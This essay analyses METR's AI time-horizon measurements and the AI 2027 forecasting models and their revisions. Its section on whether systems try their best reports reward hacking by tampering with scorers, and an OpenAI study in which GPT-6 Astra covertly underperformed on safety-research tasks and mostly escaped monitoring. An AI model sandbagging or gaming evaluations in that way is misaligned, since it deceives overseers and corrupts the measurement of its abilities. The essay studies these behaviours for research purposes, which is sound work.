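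He then tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the results. One capped success at 99.5%, to allow for occasional blunders. Another used a curve with much thicker tails, and several assumed no particular shape. For recent models, reasonable alternatives cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all systems best predicted results left out of the fit. By that test, METR's practice of estimating a separate slope for each system adds more noise than information.

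METR had also been flattening its curves by mistake. Until 3 March 2026, its code included a regularisation term, a penalty that statisticians use to stop a model from fitting noise. This term penalised steep slopes for no good reason, and correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Earlier models' horizons changed less. Nobody had chosen to assume that success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so critics could have found this assumption only in METR's code, not in its description of the method.

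### Noisy human times and a few influential tasks

The formula treats *t* as exact, but people differ widely in how long they take. Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. These errors don't cancel out, because the longest recorded times are disproportionately overestimates, so a system that passes those tasks gets too much credit.

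Barry tried two corrections. The first capped task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. The second added more noise to the human times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third, though Barry could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

Other choices about human times push the horizon up or down. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, because a person who gives up after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer than six. Kwa leaves these attempts out because baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. He also notes that engineers at leading AI companies would be faster than METR's baseliners, so timing them instead would shorten the horizons.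 Timing people who already knew the project would also shorten them. METR says its two-hour tasks are best understood as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

A few tasks can affect the horizon as much as any of these choices. About 15% of the suite is public, so developers could have trained on those tasks, deliberately or not. Leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by no more than 10% for most models, but cuts it by 40% for Opus 4.6. Almost all of the difference comes from five machine-learning research problems that METR took from the RE-Bench benchmark. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of the five, where the previous model, Opus 4.5, never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised them. He suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at this type of problem.

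The table shows how Barry's alternatives change the estimate for Opus 4.6. Some of the figures are worked back from the percentages he gives.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 h | 1 h 10 min |
| One slope for all systems | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 50 min |
| Corrected for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
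| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

All the 50% figures lie within METR's 95% confidence interval. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra had joined METR, gives that interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Barry is reassured that the figures fall within it, and argues that the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of analysis. But the interval mainly reflects chance in which tasks METR included, and doesn't show that most of Barry's alternative analyses lower the estimate. The 12-hour estimate therefore seems more likely to be too high than too low, unless the failed human attempts deserve much more weight than METR gives them.

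### Tasks of equal length are not equally hard

The logistic formula also assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 26 systems by replacing the straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data. They found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and follows nearly a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

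Their models predicted unseen results better than the logistic baseline on all twelve measures, though the advantage was concentrated in AI systems of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these systems, the new estimates fell outside METR's original confidence intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the finding barely changes current horizon estimates. It matters more for interpreting the past trend, because part of the apparent progress in 2023 and 2024 occurred over a range of task lengths where extra minutes added little difficulty.

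Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated attempts by one system at the same task provide less information than they seem to, because their results are correlated. If attempts were independent, as METR's formula implies, about 60% of these sets of attempts should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, lists this correlation as one of five problems that can bias estimates from repeated runs.

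Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, which makes the 80% horizon especially hard to determine. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, gave each task its own difficulty and calculated the 80% horizon in two ways. The first is the length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty. The second uses a task picked at random, which gives a shorter horizon because a few very hard tasks lower the success rate. For one recent model, the first method gave about 110 minutes and the second about 5 minutes, compared with METR's own figure of 42 minutes.

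Moss had concluded that METR overstated 80% horizons about tenfold by considering only tasks of average difficulty. Kwa replied that METR's fit includes every task of a given length, easy or hard, so it is closer to the random-task version, and Moss accepted that this part of the criticism was wrong. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the difference arose because Moss's model treats errors in experts' estimates of task times as real differences in difficulty. Nearly the same data can thus give 80% horizons that differ by more than a factor of ten, even when the analysts agree on what to measure.

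### Why the slope survives most of these errors

If METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor. On a logarithmic scale, this shifts the whole trend line up without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler checked this on METR's data in November 2026 and found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

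A forecast date also moves only a little. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or four months of progress at the recent rate and eight at the long-run rate. Even a tenfold error shifts the date by only one to two years. This is Kwa's main defence of the method. He argues that the original paper aimed to estimate the long-run slope and when the horizon would reach a month of work, not the exact horizon of any one model. A commenter under *how to game the metr plot*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, objected that an interval as wide as METR's for Claude Opus 4.5, from under two hours to over twenty, leaves too little data for reliable conclusions. The reply was that many different success curves produce the same exponential trend. Both are right, because the objection is about the level of the horizon and the reply is about its slope.

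The defence fails for errors that grow with task length. Suppose METR has the right times for one-minute tasks but records four-hour tasks as taking eight hours. Over the range from one minute to eight hours, the true doubling time would be 13% longer than the measured one, because one of about nine measured doublings would be spurious. Over the range from one hour to eight, three measured doublings would really be two, so the true doubling time would be 50% longer. Such errors therefore barely affect the long-run trend but can create or hide a recent acceleration, a point Kwa credits to a colleague, Tom Cunningham. They are a real possibility because only about five of the thirty longest tasks have measured human times. ErnestScribbler similarly worries that METR may have had stronger baseliners on the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to test this.

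The choice of tasks can also change the slope of the trend. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The largest differences come from the choice of which years to extrapolate. Going from a 12-hour horizon to 167 hours, a month of full-time work, takes 3.8 doublings. That is 11 months at one doubling every 89 days, 14 months at 109 days and more than two years at seven months. In January 2026, when Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon at about five hours, Cotra noted that the long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A doubling every 3.6 months would have implied about 48 hours.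 She set her median at 24 hours, raising it in case the recent, faster rate continued. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours and she considered her forecast much too conservative. She had given the long-run rate too much weight, an error that better human baselines would not have corrected.

### What the suite leaves out

All of this evidence comes from relatively tidy tasks. METR rates its tasks on sixteen forms of "messiness" that tend to make real work harder to define or score than a test. The average task has 3.2 of them, and no task has more than eight. In METR's original paper, AI systems did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically.

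The horizon also depends on the field. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the system operates a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In some kinds of work, the time a task takes a human is a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. Kwa mentions that OpenAI found no relation between price and a model's success rate on a set of freelance programming jobs, and he doesn't know why. A job's price should roughly track the hours involved.

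Every task in the suite is self-contained and requires no collaboration, but most projects that take people months involve other people. Kwa asks whether a system with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. The suite contains no tasks that could settle this, so a horizon of that length, extrapolated from the trend line, has no clear meaning.

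METR has responded to concerns about its narrow tasks by arguing that other fields show similar exponential growth from different starting points, so the slope may carry over even though the level does not. A critic writing at Transformer, a publication that covers AI, replies that those fields are not independent evidence because many of their human times are also guesses, their tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train heavily for all of them. Kwa concedes part of this, saying that any task a program can score can also be used for training, which makes it hard to create such tasks without overstating real-world ability. If companies increasingly train for this kind of work, the slope will also overstate progress elsewhere.

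*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates time horizons on real work, using data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. According to Faisal, Naam puts the horizon for an 80% success rate at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google. Naam's estimates of what METR's chart implies are 33 and 41 times longer. Naam inferred those longer horizons, which METR did not measure, from a capability index, a single score that combines results on many benchmarks. Analysts can disagree by more than a factor of ten about an 80% horizon even on METR's own data, so the ratios are too uncertain to take literally, but they are large enough to suggest a real gap.

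Naam's claim that the gap is widening matters more for forecasts, because it concerns the slope. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months at one company is a short period, and staff may have handed over harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. Still, a forecaster who applies METR's slope to ordinary research work assumes that the gap stays constant, and the first data suggest that it is widening.

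Other critics think METR understates progress. A commenter defending the analysis in *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that a fixed success rate is the wrong standard. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so a system that succeeds on 30% of month-long projects might already match people, even though it falls well short of 50%. Comparing AI with human success at each task length would show faster progress towards human level. This comparison depends even more on good human data, because it uses baseliners' failure rates as well as their times.

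### Running out of tasks

A benchmark saturates when systems pass nearly all of it. The curve then crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks, where no results constrain it. METR reached this point in May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR added no later models to that version of the chart.

METR published a successor on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The new suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

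The new suite extends to longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates, because timing several experts on a task that takes weeks is slow and expensive, and many would not finish. Expert guesses were the weakest data in the old suite, where they mainly affected the longest tasks. In the new suite they underlie most of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian add that the relation between time and difficulty may not be steady beyond a day. It could be unusually steep, or it could be flat again, as it was between 2 and 30 minutes, so that a small gain in ability would greatly lengthen the horizon.

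METR also added some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports, however, that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are too few such tasks to fit a trend, so the exponential line still mainly describes work that a program can check.

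### Whether the system tries its best and plays fair

In fitting its curve, METR treats a pass as evidence that a system can do a task and a failure as evidence that it can't. These inferences hold only if the system tries its best and doesn't cheat.

Cheating here, which researchers call reward hacking, means getting a passing score without doing the work, for example by tampering with the scoring program. After every evaluation, METR uses language models, keyword searches and staff to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review the flagged runs and correct the scores. METR also checks that a system had enough computing budget to finish, and tries out different software tools beforehand, so that avoidable failures don't count against the system. The horizon of a leading system depends on so few long tasks that a handful of undetected cheats could add hours to it, much as the public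 tasks did for Opus 4.6.

Holding back is harder to detect, because a system that quietly gives up leaves much the same record as one that can't do the task. In November 2026 OpenAI described a case in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as AI capabilities research, but only about 10% on matched tasks framed as safety research. It didn't disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the underperformance.

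That study didn't use METR's tasks and doesn't show that the model held back on them. But if the odds of success fell by the same proportion across a whole suite, a system with a slope of 0.6 would get a horizon roughly 2.5 times too short. An equal loss of effort in every system would leave the doubling time unchanged. However, OpenAI found essentially no gap in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and if only newer systems hold back, the trend will look slower than it is. More cheating by newer systems would make it look faster. The argument that the trend's slope is robust therefore assumes that honesty and effort stay roughly constant from one generation to the next, which better curve fitting can't check.

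### Several curves through the same past

Even with perfect measurements, a forecaster would still have to decide what line to draw through them. Moss fitted four to METR's data. One was the standard straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means exponential growth. Two others allowed growth to speed up, and the fourth levelled off. All four fitted about equally well. Their average dates for reaching two much longer horizons were far apart:

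| Shape of the trend | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law (free to speed up or slow down) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (speeding up) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

Three of the four curves reach horizons of one month and 125 years, and the fourth reaches neither. The three curves' dates differ by less than a year for the one-month horizon and by two and a half years for the 125-year horizon. By comparison, switching from tasks of average difficulty to random ones at an 80% success rate delays the one-month date by 11 to 20 months, depending on the curve. Moss also tried a curve on which the horizon becomes infinite at a particular date, but the data did not move his estimate of that date from where his starting assumptions had put it.

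Kwa objected that Moss had left out the older models. With data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, he expected an exponential and a slightly accelerating power law to fit best. Moss added the older models and found that the four curves still fitted about equally well, though none fitted well around a visible bend in the trend in about 2024. In the original paper, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve, but it didn't test the milder forms of acceleration that Moss tried. METR rejects a levelling-off curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would give very different ceilings. That is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it also means that the data can't rule one out.

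Forecasters therefore have to choose the shape of the growth curve on other grounds. Kwa finds one argument for acceleration persuasive. An AI system that could do everything people can would have an infinite horizon, because there would be no limit on the length of its tasks. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so growth would have to speed up before such a system arrived. The argument doesn't establish when, and forecasts that put the acceleration in 2027 or in 2040 can fit the same measurements.

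## The AI 2027 timelines model: assuming the shape of growth

The best-known forecast to use an accelerating curve came with AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025, and almost a million people visited the website within weeks. The turning point in the scenario is the automation of coding. The group also released a forecasting model to explain why this could happen so soon, and shared its code so outsiders could test each assumption. Correcting the problems they found moved the model's central date by more than two years.

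### How the model reaches 2027

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has engineers, each finishing tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer.

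The simpler of the two models extrapolates METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. It starts from 15 minutes, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025. The forecaster then chooses the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of human work, while Lifland chose 10 years because he expected METR's tasks to be easier than real work of the same length. Both used a median doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between the doubling times since 2019 (7 months) and since 2024 (3.5 months).

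Lifland and Jurkovic also had to estimate how likely the doubling time was to change. Lifland gave a 45% probability to a constant doubling time, 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to subexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% more. Jurkovic gave the same three cases 50%, 40% and 10%.

If every doubling takes 4.5 months, ten doublings take 45 months. If the first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten take 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹) months, or about 29. Infinitely many would take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the accelerating curve reaches infinity in the time the steady curve takes to double ten times.

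The table applies this to three possible requirements for a superhuman coder. The longest, 1,200 years, is the upper end of Lifland's 80% range. A working year has 2,000 hours.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months | 71 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months | 168 months |
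| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months | 365 months |
| Infinite | – | never | 45 months | never |

Jurkovic's and Lifland's estimates of the time horizon a superhuman coder needs differed by a factor of 80. That difference shifts the forecast by more than two years if growth is steady, but by less than eight months if growth accelerates. Nobody knows what horizon is enough, and assuming accelerating growth makes that uncertainty look almost unimportant.

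The model then makes three adjustments. It adds about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models internally than they have released. The largest adjustment is for AI's help with AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing power. AI's help would multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by about 1.1 at the start and, on Lifland's estimate, by 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. Progress therefore accelerates in calendar time even in the "exponential" case, where the doubling time is otherwise constant. In the published code, with Lifland's central inputs, this adjustment cuts the wait from 77 months to about 40 in that case, and from 41 to about 21 if doublings get shorter.

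Lifland and Jurkovic drew most inputs at random from ranges and ran the calculation thousands of times. Lifland's median from the model was August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039. He didn't fully believe this result, and his own median was 2030 after he allowed for things outside the model, while Jurkovic's and Kokotajlo's were 2028. The scenario used 2027 because it was the most likely single year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the group had tried to follow the most likely course on the big questions, then filled in details that were each unlikely.

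Their second and preferred model starts with the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. It then adds the time needed to close several gaps between that benchmark and real work, such as handling huge codebases or working without automatic feedback. Leaving out the gap in time horizon, the central guesses for closing these gaps at the 2024 pace of progress total about 25 months for Lifland, 17 for Jurkovic, and 62 for forecasters at the company FutureSearch. FutureSearch says in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* that it endorsed the method, but with its inputs the model gave a median of 2032 instead of 2027 or 2028.

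### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long examination of the model and its code. The most striking objection in titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* concerns the accelerating curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had described it only in words, so titotal worked out the equation:

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × (1 − *αt*/*T*₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − *α*))

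Here *H*₀ is the starting horizon, *T*₀ the first doubling time and *α* the 10% reduction. The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at *t* = *T*₀/*α*. The starting horizon has no effect on that date. When a Reddit user started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. For Lifland's ten-year requirement, a starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the accelerating curve by only eight months, compared with 13 years for the steady curve.

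The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. The reasoning is that doublings get easier because the AI has become more capable, so a system with a much shorter horizon would be at an earlier and slower point on the same curve. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, but it means the forecast depends on today's doubling time and the rate at which it shrinks, and that rate was a guess.

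That guess had no error range, so every accelerating run used exactly 10%, although the choice greatly affects the result. For Lifland's requirement, before any help from AI research, a 5% reduction gives 51 months and a 15% reduction gives 28. Lifland had already added a range in an update dated May 2025, but it moved the median by only about a month because values above and below 10% largely cancel out. Leaving out the range mainly makes a forecast look too certain. titotal also objected that the starting horizon was fixed at exactly 15 minutes, but this matters less because doubling or halving it moves the date by at most about one doubling time.

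titotal then ran the model backwards to see whether it reproduced the past. With acceleration and AI-assisted research combined, the curve didn't match METR's earlier measurements at all. It also implied that AI progress was already 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%.

The AI Futures Project traced much of this to a bug. The code was supposed to interpolate the *extra* speed that AI gives to research, which is the multiplier minus one, but it interpolated the whole multiplier. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the intended formula gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87, but the code gave √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Fixing this alone delayed the median by nine months and made the accelerating curve fit past data much better and the steady one worse. The project admitted that the good fit was partly luck, since it hadn't tested the model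 on past data before publishing.

Even a good fit to past data would have done little to show which forecast was right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, about equally well to METR's data. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. Moss later found the same problem with four other curves. titotal also sketched six stories about AI progress that each arguably fitted the data, with superhuman coders arriving in less than a year, in ten years or never.

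Some of the code didn't do what a reader of the write-up would expect. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores to estimate when AI would match the best humans, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand. The authors replied that the fitted curve had informed those dates and that the write-up had listed them. Titotal then withdrew the accusation of falsehood. The authors agreed that the explanation was unclear, and later that the RE-Bench step had little point.

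A graph on the AI 2027 website, which the authors also shared on social media, showed an accelerating curve running through METR's data, with a caption saying that each doubling got 15% easier. The model hadn't produced this curve, and it used 10% rather than 15%. Months later, the authors discovered that the curve didn't match its caption either, because of another bug. They apologised, but pointed out that the graph had predicted faster progress in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so comparing new AI systems with it had understated the support for their forecast. They were probably right about the direction of the error. But readers could still learn little about the model from seeing new results land near the curve.

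### When growth should start to speed up

titotal and the authors disagreed most about whether accelerating growth deserved so much weight. Lifland and Jurkovic had given few reasons, and one of them pointed the wrong way. They had argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training, which made acceleration more likely. titotal showed that shorter delays make progress look faster than it is, because later models appear on the chart closer to the date when they were trained. The authors dropped the argument.

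They stood by two other arguments. The first, which Kwa also finds persuasive, is that growth must speed up if AI is ever to reach an infinite horizon. titotal found an infinite horizon hard to understand, since it seems to involve tasks that would take a person forever. The AI Futures Project replied that the horizon measures AI against people, so an infinite one only requires the AI to succeed often enough at whatever people can do, however long it takes them. The AI also gets more time and computing power for longer tasks.

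The other argument is that long projects depend on planning, splitting up work and noticing mistakes, while short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge. A person uses the same planning skills whether a project takes one year or two, so an AI that learns to plan well might improve at all long tasks at once, making later doublings easier. titotal doubted this, suspecting that an amateur could do a week-long job by following tutorials but would need real experience for a year-long one. AI also has far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from.

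Both arguments apply mainly to long horizons, but in the accelerating runs of the original April model, acceleration began at a horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland later wrote that his intuition was for substantial acceleration to begin somewhere between weeks and months. If the doubling time stays at 4.5 months until the horizon reaches one month, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, reaching Lifland's ten-year requirement takes 63 months, not counting any help from AI in the research. That is much closer to the 73 months it takes with steady growth than to the 37 months with immediate acceleration. For Jurkovic's requirement of 1.5 months, acceleration that starts at one month would make almost no difference compared with steady growth.

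The May 2025 update partly dealt with this by making acceleration more likely as the horizon grew. Acceleration began immediately in about 25% of runs and at some point in about 90%. The delayed start matches the authors' reasons better than the original model did, though titotal found it arbitrary. This change moved the median five months later. Modelling how research gets harder as the easiest discoveries run out had a larger effect, of 13 months.

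Lifland also tested his intuitions by estimating how much easier later doublings should be, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. He got a reduction of about 7% per doubling when he compared hours with weeks, and 30% when he compared weeks with years. So by his own judgement, a constant 10% was too much at short horizons and too little at long ones. He looked for a better curve that was equally simple but didn't find one, so the group kept the formula. The constant 10% is a Galilean idealisation, a distortion that the modeller would remove if he knew how. It could make the forecast too early or too late, depending on how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs.

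### Whether a flawed model is better than none

Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, together moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. They lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project paid each critic $500.

titotal drew a broader conclusion. In physics, a model needs strong theoretical reasons or a good record against data before anyone acts on it, and this one had neither. titotal had seen people base life decisions on AI 2027 and thought that its graphs and code made guesswork look rigorous. Such people would do better to make plans that hold up whatever happens with AI.

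The authors replied that they had never asked anyone to trust the model completely, and that people who don't use one still have to guess. In their words, "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone." Lifland gave the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which is expensive at first and pays off over a career. Ignoring AI assumes that it will change little for decades, while avoiding all long commitments assumes that it might change everything soon. He argued that even planning for extreme uncertainty requires deciding how much weight to give each possibility.

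A third view accepts most of the technical criticism but not the advice. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, praised the substance of the critique but objected to its title and to judging AI forecasts by the standards of physics. Someone who works on AI governance argued that far more people were ignoring AI than overreacting to it, and that saving less for a few years or moving into AI safety work seemed a reasonable hedge if there was a decent chance of very powerful AI within a lifetime. In government, there may be no plan that works for every arrival date, because a five-year strategy and a thirty-year one require different jobs and allies.

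This defence works for decisions that need only a rough probability. An official who would start preparing at a 10% chance of automated coding by 2027 should have started at either 55% or 30%. The defence fails for someone who gives up a career because automated coding by then is more likely than not, since that decision depends on the 55% figure, which was wrong. Publishing the code also helped, because it let other people find the bug, which they couldn't have done with an unstated guess.

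The model could still mislead readers about where its date came from. One reader complained that curves drawn by competent people to match their intuitions are a different kind of evidence from a simple extrapolation of measured trends. Lifland mostly agreed, but pointed out that METR's data gave the forecast some empirical support. In December 2025 the authors added a note to the forecast saying that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The note should have been there from the start, because the inputs that mattered most were judgements and the simulations could only show what followed from them.

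### The successor model

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project released a replacement, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It forecasts when AI will reach a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. This is somewhat easier to reach than a superhuman coder. The model still extrapolates METR's time horizon, but as a function of effective compute instead of time, so the horizon grows more slowly if growth in computing power or research staff slows.

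The new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one. With central inputs, the old model gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 with accelerating horizons and in September 2028 without. The new one, with accelerating horizons, gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI in research before coding is fully automated | about 2 years |
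| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | about 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | about 1 year |
| New estimates for other inputs, mostly about time horizons | about 1 year |

Only about seven months of this correction came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the old model predicted. Most of the rest came from a revised view of how AI research works. The old model's developers had assumed, without noticing, that software gains don't get harder to achieve, so doubling research effort would double the pace of progress indefinitely. titotal had concentrated on the accelerating curve, but the treatment of AI-assisted research accounted for a larger share of the correction.

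Some newspapers reported the new dates as a retreat from a prediction of 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that these articles contained substantial errors. The authors' medians had always been later than the scenario's date, and they moved less than the model's did. Lifland's median went from 2030 to mid-2032, even though the new milestone was easier. He had lengthened his original forecast to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, and the model did contain some.

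The new model is also very sensitive to the shape of growth. Its "doubling difficulty growth factor" multiplies the effective compute needed for each successive doubling of the horizon. A factor of 0.9 corresponds to the old 10% reduction, and 1 means that every doubling is equally hard. The model's central estimate was 0.92. Thomas Kwa reported in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing this number could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He doubted that the time horizon was defined well enough for anyone to estimate the factor.

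How much the assumed shape of growth matters depends on the other inputs. When Kokotajlo removed the acceleration and left his other settings alone, the date moved five years later, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months that METR had measured since 2024, the date was 2030. A user who made horizon growth exponential on the model's website got 2042. The shape matters most when the forecaster also assumes slow doubling and a very long required horizon, because the horizon then has to grow for longer before it reaches the milestone.

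Kwa built a simpler model to test what happens without this assumption. It has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year at the start of 2026, and that the share of AI research that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. He deliberately left out accelerating horizons and the possibility that AI automates everything. The model's median date for automating 99% of AI research was still 2032.

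This suggests that a forecast in the early 2030s doesn't depend on accelerating horizons. But the confirmation is weak, because Kwa took his inputs partly from other forecasting models and chose his long-run growth in computing power to approximate the AI Futures Model's. He also spent only about 15 hours on the work and didn't put much weight on the exact date.

### The 2026 revisions

In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought METR's trend would more likely than not slow within a year or two. Companies had been rapidly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and he expected this to become too expensive to continue at the same pace. The trend stayed fast over the following months, and in April *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to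 mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Much of the change came from new data. METR's larger task suite showed a steeper recent trend, and new models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. But Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. No measurement connects a horizon to the automation of a company's coding, so a forecaster can change this input by a factor of three after trying a new model.

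In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged this weakness in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponded to the Automated Coder, and that disagreement about acceleration could lead to vastly different predictions. They therefore added two other ways to estimate the effective compute the milestone requires.

They prefer the one based on labour speed-up, the factor by which AI makes a company's engineers faster. A simple version assumes that the extra speed (the speed-up minus one) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder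 in May 2028.

Estimates of today's speed-up vary widely. A METR study found that AI made developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In Anthropic's April 2026 survey of its staff, the average estimate was fourfold. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, a speed-up of 1.2 today gives a forecast of May 2029, and a fourfold one gives September 2027. Those dates are less than two years apart, whereas Kwa got a range of two decades by varying the shape of horizon growth. But both dates assume that the extra speed keeps doubling at a steady rate, and the evidence for that rate is thin. It comes largely from Anthropic's staff surveys, and staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If their enthusiasm has grown as the models have improved, the measured doubling time is too short.

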